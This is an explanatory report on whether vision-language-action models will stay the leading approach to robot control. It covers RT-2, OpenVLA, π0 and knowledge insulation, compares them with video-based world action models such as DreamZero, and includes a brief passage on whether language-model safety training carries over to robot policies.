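# Whether vision-language-action models will stay the dominant approach to robot control

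## What vision-language-action models are and what it means to be dominant

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers start with a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that accepts pictures as well as text and answers in text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs motor commands. Google DeepMind introduced the name and the method in 2023, and most general-purpose robot control programs since then have followed it. By 2026 several other methods were competing with it. Whether VLAs will stay dominant depends heavily on how dominance is defined.

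### How a robot learns to act

Roboticists call the program that turns a robot's observations into its next movements a *policy*. The observation usually consists of images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and the current positions of the robot's joints. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps the task and the interaction so far to a probability distribution over actions. The paper also notes that a policy is harder to train than, say, an image classifier, because its actions change what the cameras see next. A policy can therefore fit its training data very well and still fail in situations its own movements create.

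Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, a computer records the images and the movements, and the network learns to predict the movements from the images. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a pair of cheap arms learned to open a small condiment cup and slot a battery into place with 80–90% success, from only about ten minutes of demonstrations per task. But errors compound in imitation learning. A small mistake puts the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, which makes the next prediction worse, and the arm drifts further off.

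To reduce drift, Zhao and colleagues had the network predict a short sequence of future actions, called an *action chunk*, in one run instead of a single action. With chunks of *k* actions, the robot makes *k* times fewer decisions during a task, so it has fewer chances to drift. The drawback is that the robot acts partly on old pictures, and in the simplest version it does not look again until it has finished the chunk. Zhao and colleagues lessened this problem by running the network at every step and averaging the overlapping predictions. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, chunks are now standard in VLAs that handle objects, while most VLAs that steer a robot through buildings still predict one step at a time.

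Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations. The network tries actions, a reward signal scores the result (such as how far the robot walked or whether it fell), and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This takes an enormous number of attempts, many of which would break a real robot, so most training happens in a physics simulator, and engineers then transfer the network to the real robot. A VLA can also combine the two methods, learning first by imitation and then improving from its own attempts.

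Recordings of robots are scarce. In 2024 the largest datasets of robots handling objects held between 100,000 and a million examples (Kim, Pertsch et al., 2024, *OpenVLA*), while the best vision-language models had learned from billions of images and words. A VLA therefore uses a VLM as its *backbone*, the large pretrained network that a policy starts from and that does most of its processing. Developers hope that knowing what a strawberry is will help a robot pick one up.

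### From RT-2 to a common recipe

Google DeepMind announced RT-2, the first VLA, on 28 July 2023. RT-2 represents actions as text. It describes each movement with eight numbers: a flag for stopping or continuing, three numbers for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far the gripper opens. In the technical paper, also titled *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) divide the range of each continuous quantity into 256 bins, so that a movement becomes a string of whole numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". A VLM can learn to write that string just as it writes a sentence. The robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues trained the VLM on a mixture of this data and its original web data, and found that it handled new situations better than when they trained it on robot data alone.

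The best-known example is in Chebotar and Yu's (2023) announcement of RT-2. Given the command "move coke can to Taylor Swift", the robot moved the can to a picture of the singer. Its knowledge of who she was came from the web, since nothing in the kitchen recordings could have taught it that. With objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1, a much smaller network without a VLM backbone. The two did about equally well on tasks from the robot data.

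Size alone does not explain the gain, because a five-billion-parameter version of RT-2 performed very poorly when Brohan and colleagues trained it from scratch, without the VLM's weights. They also reported two limits. Web data gave the robot new uses for motions it already had, but no new motions. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and made only one to three decisions a second. Advocates of rival methods still raise both limits as objections.

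RT-2 was closed, so few people outside Google could build on it. In June 2024, Kim and colleagues released OpenVLA, whose weights and training code anyone could download. It had seven billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot episodes pooled from many laboratories. Over 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2. It produced about six actions a second on a single high-end gaming card, and a laboratory could adapt it to its own robot on similar hardware.

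A few months later the startup Physical Intelligence kept the VLM and dropped the idea of actions as text. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, placed a second, smaller set of weights beside a three-billion-parameter backbone. This *action expert*, with 300 million parameters, reads the backbone's internal features and turns them into motor commands as continuous numbers, with no bins. It uses a method called flow matching. The expert begins with a chunk of pure random noise and corrects it in ten small steps, each of the form

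$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \delta = 0.1,$$

where $A^{\tau}$ is the partly cleaned-up chunk, $o$ is the observation, and $v_\theta$ is the expert's estimate of the direction that leads from noise towards a plausible movement. The large backbone has to process the images and the instruction only once per chunk; only the small expert runs ten times. That made it possible to produce 50 actions at a go and to control a robot at up to 50 commands a second, fast enough to fold laundry. The model had learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data.

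The pairing of a VLM with an action expert then spread quickly. In June 2026, *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), a paper on an open robot system, described recent work on robot manipulation as designing and improving VLAs, most with backbones of two to four billion parameters. Training recipes have changed considerably since OpenVLA and π0.

### The rivals

*World action models* (WAMs) start from a pretrained video or image generator instead of a VLM, and learn to predict a scene's future frames together with the robot's actions. The best-known example is DreamZero. Supporters argue that video teaches a network how things move, which captions and photographs do not.

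*Latent world models* also predict the future, but as compact features rather than pixels, so the network doesn't have to reproduce details such as the pattern on a tablecloth. The main example is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which can be used to control a robot by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal.

*Simulation-trained controllers* are usually small networks trained to control a robot's movement, using reinforcement learning in a physics simulator. They are used mostly for balance and walking, and many take no language input.

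*Purpose-built networks* take their design and main training data from robotics. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) contrasts OpenVLA with Octo, an early purpose-built network that has only 93 million parameters and learned from 800,000 robot episodes without starting from a VLM.

These families overlap. Kadam and Parsa list several VLAs that predict future images or features, and at least one WAM that has added the kind of reasoning module VLMs supply. A forecast that depends only on labels could therefore turn out right or wrong on a technicality.

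### Four things "dominant" can mean

One meaning of dominance is having the largest share of research papers. VLAs very probably lead by this measure, though good counts are hard to find. Of the 89 works that Kadam and Parsa review, 50 are VLAs, but they set out to survey VLAs, so the ratio is weak evidence about the field as a whole. WAMs now have their own survey, *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026). Paper counts also favour models that university laboratories can download and adapt cheaply, which since 2024 has meant VLAs.

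Top places in real-robot rankings are a better guide to what works, though a limited one. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest ranking so far, based on 5,699 blind side-by-side comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, in September and October 2026. It ranked five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents with no robot-specific training, and the agents did roughly as well as the VLAs. It included no WAMs, so a VLA's high rank is not evidence that VLAs beat WAMs. The rankings also varied by robot. After every VLA had trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task, the agreement between rankings on different robots was 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

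An investor might care most about dominance as a share of deployed robots, but this is the hardest meaning to pin down. If every robot counts, the dominant ones are factory arms that replay programmed motions and vacuum cleaners that use no large model. If only robots with learned policies count, the total includes walking robots with simulation-trained controllers, even those without a language model. Kadam and Parsa give some indirect evidence about VLA deployment. The main models with reported hardware all run on desktop or data-centre processors, and small on-robot computers run only the lighter part of split systems. That suggests VLAs are still some way from mass use, although commercial systems may be ahead of published ones.

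Finally, a method can be dominant by controlling the layer that decides what to do. Many robots have a slow layer that interprets the scene and chooses the next step, and a fast layer that carries it out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this division in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* and test how far a language model can get without the fast layer. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no robot training for the purpose, direct control of simulated arms on 42 tasks. Ordinary software only converted its chosen targets into joint movements. It succeeded in 22.5% of trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 public robot policies. On the tasks that demand precision, it succeeded in 4% of trials, compared with about 17% for that same policy. Two other language models with the same controls succeeded less than 2% of the time, so the result is about GPT-6 Astra rather than language models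 in general. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 models take another approach, in which they plan the task, then write and run control code. Language models could therefore gain more control of the deciding layer while VLAs, in the strict sense, become less dominant.

A humanoid shows how the answers come apart. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 is a VLA with three billion parameters, and its release notes document whole-body control through SONIC, a separate controller with at most 42 million parameters that learned to track 700 hours of recorded human motion. Suppose someone asks such a robot to fetch a cup. The VLA, with its language backbone, reads the request, finds the cup and settles where the body and hands should go. SONIC works out the joint commands that get them there without a fall. A count of papers would file the pair under VLAs, and a leaderboard would probably do the same. Yet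 SONIC can also follow a person in a virtual-reality headset, with no language model involved, so a count of deployed robots could find more copies of the small controller than of the VLA. The language model picks the task all the same, and the controller, with under 2% of the parameters, keeps the robot on its feet. (Such layered designs are common on humanoids, because a policy that decides a few times a second cannot keep a body balanced.)

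The deciding layer, which turns a request into a plan, matters most for AI safety. Developers put a lot of work into training language models to refuse harmful requests, and a robot policy built from such a model might keep some of that training, a hope referred to here as inherited alignment. Whether it survives months of training on robot data is an open question, but a video generator or a balance controller has little or nothing of the kind to pass on. If one of those became the deciding layer, the robot might treat a request to hurt a bystander no differently from a request to fetch a cup, unless its makers built in a separate safeguard. A simulation-trained leg controller under a language model is much less of a worry, since the request still passes through the language model first. The forecast therefore affects whether safety researchers should focus now on carrying the safety training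 of language models over to robots or on building something equivalent for systems that never had it.

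## The case that language backbones will last

Some of the strongest advocates of building robot policies on language models helped to invent the method. Karol Hausman worked on RT-2 at Google. In 2024 he, Sergey Levine and five others founded Physical Intelligence, which developed π0. Levine, who is also a professor at Berkeley, has argued in several long interviews that a robot needs a great deal of knowledge about the world before practice helps it much, and that pretrained language models already contain a lot of that knowledge.

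### What robot data leaves out

Levine came to this view after trying the opposite approach. At Google, his group set up robot arms in a conference room and had them grasp objects over and over, with no prior knowledge. He recalled in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, a 2026 interview, that the arms learned to grasp all sorts of things, but that the skill was a poor basis for learning anything more complex. Learning to pick up objects does not teach a robot what to do with them.

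Hausman gave a similar history of the whole field in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from late 2025. He said engineers first wrote rules by hand, then trained separate networks for seeing, planning and moving, and then trained one network to turn camera pixels directly into motor commands. The single network needed a huge amount of data and often failed at tasks that required common sense. To learn common sense from robot recordings alone, a robot would have to experience every situation in advance, but pretraining on the web exposes a model to descriptions of many of them.

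In September 2025, Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that a vision-language model can make a reasonable guess at what happens to someone who walks past a sign warning of a slippery floor, and that no self-driving car of 2009 could have done so. Some of the robots' mistakes also suggest this kind of general knowledge. During a test of π0.5, the successor to π0, a robot that was putting away utensils failed to open the drawer, moved over to the oven and began putting them in there. Levine compared this to what a child might do. The mistake makes some sense because an oven is a container with a door, but a single anecdote doesn't show whether the policy got that idea from the web or from its robot recordings.

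Levine also argues that the problems left in robotics increasingly resemble the ones that developers of language-model agents already work on, so more of their tools apply. When the company started, its main difficulty was getting basic motor skills to work at all. By May 2026, he said in Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), the main difficulty was making decisions within long tasks. One robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away as clean. Its grip was fine, but it did not account for the plate being dirty again. This argument is probably the best reason to expect language backbones to last, because it gets stronger as robots improve.

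Language also makes robots easier to teach. While building π0.5, Levine's team found that once the policy was competent enough, they could improve it by standing next to the robot and giving it spoken instructions, such as "pick up the cup" and "put the cup in the sink." More recent policies write a short plan before they act, and a person can correct the plan afterwards by typing what it should have been. These methods take a microphone or a keyboard, whereas correcting the robot's movements takes an operator with remote controls. A household robot will have to understand sentences anyway if people are to give it standing orders, such as making dinner at six and doing laundry on Saturdays.

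Levine told Patel that text provides knowledge in a more useful form than video, even though video shows the physical world directly, because people who write have already picked out what matters to them. A model that has to predict everything seen by a camera pointed out of a window could use all its capacity on the clouds and none on the pedestrians. He added that the idea of getting intelligence from video prediction is older than the idea of getting it from text, yet text produced useful systems first.

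These arguments support the need for prior knowledge more firmly than the need for language. Levine was sceptical of language at first, since monkeys do impressive things without it, and he concluded in The Peterman Post that "what's important is not language, it's prior knowledge". If a video model came to hold as much usable knowledge, most of his reasoning would apply to it too. A robot could also take spoken orders without a language backbone, since video generators accept written prompts and a separate language model could pass instructions to any kind of policy.

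### How action training damages the backbone

Web knowledge helps a robot only if it survives training on robot data, and a simple training method may erase much of it. Suppose developers attach a new action expert to a VLM and train the two together on robot recordings. The expert starts with random weights, so its early errors carry almost no information about how to see or read. But training uses those errors to adjust the weights of the entire network, including the backbone. Robot recordings are also narrow. If the scene alone reveals the task, as a crumpled shirt on a table might, the network can score well without using the instruction.

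*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, May 2025) found that simply adding an action expert slowed training and weakened the transfer of knowledge from the vision-language model. The robots also became worse at following instructions.

Hancock and colleagues, in *Actions as Language*, also from 2025, blame a mismatch between the two kinds of data. A VLM is trained on text and images, and strings of motor commands resemble neither. Their method, VLM2VLA, describes each movement in ordinary English, so that robot data looks more like the model's original training data. The model can then be adapted with a small change. They leave the original weights alone and train only a small set of added ones, a technique known as low-rank adaptation. In visual question-answering tests and more than 800 trials on real robots, the model kept its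 core abilities, and the robot could follow instructions in languages absent from its robot data. But a model that has to write a sentence for each movement is too slow to match π0's 50 commands a second.

### The modern recipe, step by step

During 2025, Physical Intelligence developed a method that keeps both the knowledge and the speed. For example, a robot with two arms and 14 moving parts, including the grippers, might be told to fold a shirt.

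The backbone first takes in the camera images and the instruction. A vision encoder cuts each image into patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers like those the language model uses for words. The backbone then processes the images, words and joint positions together. In π0.5, it can also write an intermediate step in text, such as picking up a plate, before the robot moves.

During training, the backbone also learns to predict the robot's movements as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. RT-2 did this by giving every number its own token. At 50 commands a second, a robot with 14 moving parts would need 700 tokens for one second of movement, each nearly identical to that part's previous token. A network can predict such data well by copying earlier tokens, so it learns little. FAST, which Pertsch and colleagues published in January 2025, compresses the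 movement first. According to AI Engineer, it combines two standard tools, the discrete cosine transform and byte-pair encoding. The transform rewrites each part's path as a sum of slow and fast waves. Smooth movements consist almost entirely of slow waves, so most of the values for fast waves round to zero. Byte-pair encoding then replaces each common combination of values with a single token. For shirt folding, this reduces 700 tokens to about 53. Physical Intelligence reports that FAST made training a general policy five times faster.

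FAST is slow when the robot is running because the backbone has to produce the tokens one after another. On a high-end gaming card, this took about three quarters of a second per chunk, compared with about a tenth of a second for π0. The recipe therefore uses the tokens to train the backbone and an action expert like π0's to control the robot.

The expert's flow-matching loss, the error that training makes as small as possible, is

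$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\bigl\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\bigr\rVert^2\,\right], \qquad A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $A$ is a chunk of actions from a recording and $\varepsilon$ is a chunk of random noise of the same size. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how the two are mixed. The mixture $A^{\tau}$ is pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and the recorded movement at $\tau = 1$. As before, $o$ is the observation and $v_\theta$ is the expert's estimate, where $\theta$ stands for the expert's weights. The expert should output $A - \varepsilon$, the straight path from the noise to the recorded movement. The squared double bars sum the squared errors over every number in the chunk, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many recordings, draws of noise and values of $\tau$.

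For example, if the recorded action is a single number, 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.25, then the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following that output for the remaining three quarters of the path gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the recorded action. When the robot is running, there is no recorded action, so the expert can follow only its own estimates.

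Flow matching helps when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them reached around a mug from the left and half from the right. A network trained to predict a single movement by minimising squared error would learn the average and drive the gripper into the mug. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to a movement around the left and others to one around the right.

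*Knowledge insulation* is named for the next step, in which the expert takes the backbone's features as input but the training algorithm sends no corrections back through them. Errors in the continuous commands therefore change only the expert. The backbone still learns about movement because it is trained to predict the FAST tokens, just as it was once trained to predict words. The expert has no access to those tokens, since it could otherwise copy the answer from them. Driess and colleagues also tried freezing the backbone, which would fully protect its knowledge, but the resulting policy failed. Evidently, a VLM's features do not contain enough information about movement until training on robot data has changed them.

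Web data stays in the training mixture throughout. Between batches of robot recordings, the backbone still trains on captioning pictures, answering questions about them and locating objects in them, skills it might otherwise lose. RT-2 already used this method in 2023.

In tests by Driess and colleagues, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach the same performance, and the insulated model followed instructions better. π0.5 suggests that a small amount of the right robot data can be enough to teach a policy a lot when it is combined with outside knowledge. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores, from around 100 homes. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training, and the rest came from other robots, the web and related sources. After training, the policy could clean kitchens and bedrooms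 in homes that were not in its training data, though far from perfectly.

When the researchers left out the web data, performance dropped most clearly on instructions that named a kind of object missing from the robot data. Scores on whole chores changed much less. This fits the theory well, since web knowledge should help a robot identify objects, but it also shows that the web data gave only limited help on chores whose objects were already familiar.

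### Does describing a scene teach a robot how it changes?

Critics of the recipe argue that preserving what a VLM has learned does little to give a robot the knowledge it needs about how actions affect the physical world. A VLM has learned to match pictures with words. A caption might mention a hand tilting a full cup, but the model never has to predict where the water goes, how fast, or what would have happened if the hand had stopped sooner.

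The most direct test is *VLM4VLA*, a comparison from January 2026. It converted a range of VLMs into robot policies in the same minimal way, adding only a few new weights, so that differences in the results would come from the VLMs. On three benchmarks, starting from a VLM consistently beat training the same network from scratch. But a VLM's general ability did not predict well how its robot policy would perform. *VLM4VLA* also gave VLMs extra training in seven skills that sound useful for a robot, such as pointing at objects and estimating depth, but better scores on those skills did not reliably lead to better control.

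Researchers traced the VLM's main weakness in robot control to its vision encoder, not its language component. Training the encoder on data relevant to control improved the policies, even when its weights stayed frozen afterwards. Web images and captions therefore seem to lack some visual information that robots need, but developers can add at least part of it without giving up the VLM.

This result weakens one version of the case for VLAs, in which robots improve automatically whenever language models do. It weakens Levine's version less. The three benchmarks are simulated and mostly test short tasks with familiar objects, so a policy can get a top score with little of the common sense he has in mind, such as knowing not to put a dirty plate back on the rack.

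Levine concedes that watching is a weak way to learn about the physical world, so he would put robot data first. Someone who watches recordings of every sport for a year before hearing that they will be playing tennis has wasted much of that year, because they would have watched differently had they known. Similarly, he expects that a robot policy that already has a lot of experience of acting can interpret videos and simulations by connecting them with something it has done.

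He offered some evidence in The Peterman Post. His colleague Suraj Nair and a collaborator at Georgia Tech took policies trained on robot data and then added videos of people. In a small model with little robot data, the internal features for people and for robots stayed completely separate. With more data from many different robots, the features grouped by task, almost regardless of whether a person or a robot was doing it. If that holds up, the order of training matters a great deal, and developers who start with video have chosen the wrong one. But this finding about features doesn't show that a robot-first model beats a video-first model of the same size at actual work.

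More robot data also seems to close gaps in robots' abilities quickly. In autumn 2025 Benjie Holson, a former colleague of Levine's at Google's parent company, published a list of tasks he thought would be hard for current robots, such as washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Levine told Automated that Physical Intelligence solved almost all of them by collecting a little specialised data for its existing model, with no new research. In an earlier project, a policy trained on pooled recordings from 34 laboratories succeeded about 50% more often on average than the systems individual laboratories had tuned for their own tasks. Levine argues that researchers overrate the difficulty of collecting such data, which he says is expensive by academic standards but no harder than building a house or a bridge.

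To get from roughly 95% success to nearly 100%, he relies on reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. π*0.6, a policy from November 2025, was trained this way. In one test, a robot running it made espresso for 13 hours. The robot spilled coffee grounds a few times and wiped them up, but a person was giving it a new high-level instruction about every five minutes, including the one to clean.

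This evidence makes a good case for robot data, but the more a policy learns from robots, the less it may matter what its backbone learned before. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, said on the Sequoia podcast that the company's training data was by then mostly its own robot recordings, with only a little from the internet. A rival could train a video model on the same recordings. Finding out whether that model would do worse requires a comparison in which only the backbone differs, which neither the Holson tasks nor the pooled dataset provides.

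Other researchers disagree about whether robot data should come first. In July 2026, in a debate at Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading conference, Laura Smith of Physical Intelligence argued that world models should learn mainly from robot data. According to *顶会具身辩论赛实况*, a Chinese press account (张, 2026), 61% of the votes went to internet and human video and 39% to robot data. Only about a hundred researchers voted, so the result is at most a rough sign of opinion in the field. Smith's position in another round is more revealing, because it departs from the VLA in its 2023 form. She argued that world models and policies should eventually merge into one network that both predicts and acts. She lost that vote too, to people who thought separate models would run faster and be easier to debug.

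Levine has moved in the same direction. He now describes robots that plan with images as well as text. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 does this by generating images of its next goal, and he says predicted video could serve the same purpose. Text is good for deciding to open the drawer before putting the silverware away, but he thinks images are better for working out where an arm should go.

### What its advocates have forecast

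In September 2025 Levine told Patel he hoped that a robot doing something people really wanted would be in use within one or two years. When pressed, he gave a median estimate of five years, or 2030, for a robot that could run a household on its own. Hausman said he had expected the technology to take about five years to be ready for commercial use, but by late 2025 the company had already been running its first commercial deployment for about two months.

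Levine's 2026 forecast in The Peterman Post is less exact. He said robots in fairly structured workplaces might take off that year or the next, and robots in less structured places such as homes a few years later, but probably in less than a decade. He wouldn't be more specific because robotics has not yet reached the stage that language models did, where more data and larger networks brought predictable gains. If progress is slower, he expects reliability to be the reason, because a chatbot's user can rephrase a question until the answer is good enough, while a robot that needs constant supervision loses most of its value.

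These forecasts are about robots, so Levine would be right about the date even if the robots running households in 2030 had video backbones instead of language backbones. VLAs are still in the lead for now. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, wrote in September that the models behind most of the robots in the current boom still follow RT-2's basic architecture. Physical Intelligence has announced no named model since π0.7 in April 2026. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published on 13 October, the company opened its latest models to outside developers and said that the newest needs less data to learn a customer's task, but did not name it.

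Springenberg made the clearest statement about the backbone itself from inside the company, though a cautious one. He said he wouldn't be surprised if, in five or six years, the VLM had been replaced by something slightly different. He expected the data, and the way of bringing it into the model, to stay.

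## The case for video world models

Jim Fan, who leads a robotics research group at NVIDIA, thinks the replacement for the VLM has already arrived. In his talk *Robotics' End Game*, he argued that policies built on video models were taking over from VLAs. He gave the talk on 20 April 2026 at a meeting of founders and researchers in San Francisco, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). The slogan "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models" is a later summary of the talk, according to *Beyond VLAs*, a post on NVIDIA's developer site. But Sugi (2026), in *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models*, quotes Fan himself asking for a moment of silence for VLAs and telling them to rest in peace.

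### Nouns and verbs

Fan complains that most of a VLA's parameters serve language. He would rather call these models "LVAs", because language comes first in them, then vision, then action. Sugi quotes him as saying that they are therefore good at "knowledge and nouns, but not so much at physics and verbs". His example is RT-2 moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, which required new knowledge but no new motion. Brohan and colleagues had already reported that limit in 2023.

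The parameter count is the weaker half of this argument. It fits π0, whose backbone is ten times the size of its action expert, but DreamZero, the NVIDIA policy that Fan presents as the alternative, also reserves very few parameters for actions. What the large shared network learned before training on robot data matters more. A VLM learned to write text about pictures, whereas a video generator learned to produce the next frames, which it can't do well without some information about how a towel folds or where a dropped object lands. On this view, a WAM starts with much of the physics that a VLA has to learn from scarce robot recordings.

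NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the chips that these models run on, and video models usually need far more computation than VLAs. But it also develops VLAs, the GR00T series, so Fan was dismissing some of his own company's work. Views within NVIDIA also differ. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, NVIDIA's long survey of WAMs on the same developer site, finds no winner so far and presents the main arguments for video backbones as hypotheses that have not yet been tested in clean, matched comparisons.

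A small experiment in the survey shows why people find the idea attractive. The survey's author gave Veo 3.1, Google's video generator, one frame of a robot arm near a toaster and prompted it to generate a video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. Veo had no robot-specific fine-tuning, and the author made only one attempt. The arm in the video moved smoothly and did the two things in the right order. But the lever never went all the way down, the pinch gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, and the arm became a different robot. A generator like this can show roughly what the job should look like but represents the particular robot poorly, which training on robot data is meant to correct.

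Levine objected that a model that has to predict everything in view could use up its capacity on irrelevant details such as clouds. That worry applies less to modern video generators than to a model trained on footage from a camera pointed out of a window. Video generators learn to produce clips that match written descriptions, and many of these clips show purposeful actions, such as reaching for a tool.

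### Three ways to get actions out of a video model

The simplest design predicts the video first and then works out the actions from it. The second step, which roboticists call *inverse dynamics*, takes an image of the scene now and another from a moment later, and finds the movement that leads from one to the other. This is usually easier than going straight from an instruction to a movement, because an instruction like "Tidy the desk" is compatible with thousands of movements, while two images of a drawer, first closed and then slightly open with the gripper on its handle, are compatible with only a few.

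UniPi worked this way in 2023. A video generator took the current camera image and the instruction and produced a short video of the task, and a separate network inferred the actions from neighbouring frames. The team had to train its generator from scratch. NVIDIA's survey describes the cost as well beyond most robotics laboratories and gives it as one reason WAMs took several more years to catch on. They spread once anyone could download and adapt a strong video generator.

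LingBot-VA, from Ant Group, starts from a five-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan and adds 16,000 hours of robot recordings. Video and actions have separate sets of weights that exchange information at every layer, so the planned actions can also influence the predicted video. While the robot carries out one set of movements, the network is already predicting the next frames and planning the movements that follow. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) reports results competitive with leading VLAs in simulation and on real robots, particularly on long tasks. Another such policy, mimic-video, doesn't need the finished video because its action network works from the video model's internal features, which already contain a rough plan.

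A second design predicts video and actions together. GR-1, also from 2023, was a small network with about 21 million parameters, excluding its image and language encoders. It first learned to predict internet videos, then learned from robot data to predict future frames and actions at once. In CALVIN, a simulated test, a robot has to complete chains of five tasks. In the harder version, set in an environment absent from the training data, GR-1 completed 3.06 tasks on average, while the earlier methods in the comparison completed fewer than one. Newer policies have long since passed that score, but it was early evidence that learning to predict video can improve a robot's behaviour as well as its vision.

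Cosmos Policy, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2026, writes actions as extra video frames. Video generators work on a compressed form of video, in which each frame is a grid of numbers. Cosmos Policy inserts additional grids that hold motor commands instead of a picture, and the generator learns to fill these in along with the ordinary ones. Software then averages the numbers across a grid to recover the command. The pretrained network carries on with the kind of task it already does well, and it needs no separate part for actions. (Cosmos Policy also predicts video and actions together, so the second and third designs overlap.)

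### How DreamZero works

Most of Fan's case depends on DreamZero. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built it on a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan that turns a still image and a written description into a video. They added small components that translate joint positions and actions into the network's internal format and back. Then they trained all of Wan's main network on robot recordings, leaving only the text encoder, image encoder and video compressor unchanged.

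Suppose a two-armed robot has to take a hat off a mannequin, one of the test tasks. The network receives the written instruction, the joint positions and about six seconds of recent video, with all the camera views tiled into a single picture. It predicts the next 1.6 seconds as a short video and a chunk of 48 actions. Both start as random noise, and the network cleans them up together in a few steps using flow matching, the method π0 uses for actions alone. In training, the recorded video and actions always contain the same proportion of noise as each other, and the network also receives the clean video of the preceding chunks.

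Ye and colleagues describe what the network learns as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi(o_{l:l+H},\, a_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l},\, c,\, q_l) = \underbrace{\pi(o_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l},\, c,\, q_l)}_{\text{video prediction}}\;\underbrace{\pi(a_{l:l+H} \mid o_{0:l+H},\, q_l)}_{\text{inverse dynamics}}$$

Here $o$ stands for camera images, $a$ for actions, $c$ for the instruction, $q_l$ for the joint positions at the present moment $l$, and $H$ for how far ahead the network predicts. The probability of a particular future video and set of actions occurring together is the probability of that video given the instruction and what the cameras have recorded so far, multiplied by the probability of those actions given that video.

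The last term omits the instruction $c$, which probability theory alone would keep. This assumes that once the future video is given, the instruction adds nothing about how to move. That seems reasonable for reaching and carrying, but less safe for things a camera barely shows, such as how hard to squeeze an egg. The split is hoped to reduce the robot data needed, because Wan can already do much of the video prediction. Robot data then mainly has to teach the model how to turn video into movements and what this particular robot looks like. In practice, one network learns both parts at once, because Ye and colleagues expected this to keep the video and the movements better matched than two separate networks would.

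After each chunk, DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real camera images. A video generator that keeps building on its own output accumulates errors. Starting each prediction from real images keeps mistakes in one chunk's video from building up over later chunks, but those mistakes can still ruin the movements within that chunk.

### What the experiments found

Ye and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of data by remotely controlling the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on a mobile base, in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. To keep the data varied, they retired each task after 50 episodes, so the operators had to keep inventing new ones. For a second robot, a single Franka arm, the team trained on DROID, a public dataset.

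DreamZero was compared with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 using new objects in places the training data did not cover. The scores measure task progress, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Test | Trials per policy | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 10 tasks from the training data | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, 10 new tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, 20 new tasks | 40 | 49% | 33% |

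The new tasks on the AgiBot included ironing, painting with a brush and untying shoelaces. DreamZero did best at removing the hat, with 85.7%. People usually quote its average progress, which was more than twice that of the best VLA on both sets of AgiBot tasks. Complete successes were much rarer. On the Franka's new tasks, DreamZero succeeded in nine of 40 trials (22.5%), compared with five for GR00T N1.6 and three for π0.5.

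DreamZero did much better with varied training data. After a shorter training run, it scored 50% on easy pick-and-place tasks when trained on 500 hours of varied data, and 33% when trained on 500 hours of 70 tasks repeated many times. The size of the video backbone mattered even more, with a version built on a five-billion-parameter Wan model scoring 21%. Its predicted videos contained more errors, and the robot acted on them.

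DreamZero's advantage over VLAs mostly disappeared when the policies were trained for a specific task. After further training on 12 to 40 hours of recordings per task, DreamZero was clearly better than the best VLA at packing fruit into a bag, but only about level with it at folding shirts and clearing tables. A company that needs a robot for a single task might therefore see little benefit from a video backbone.

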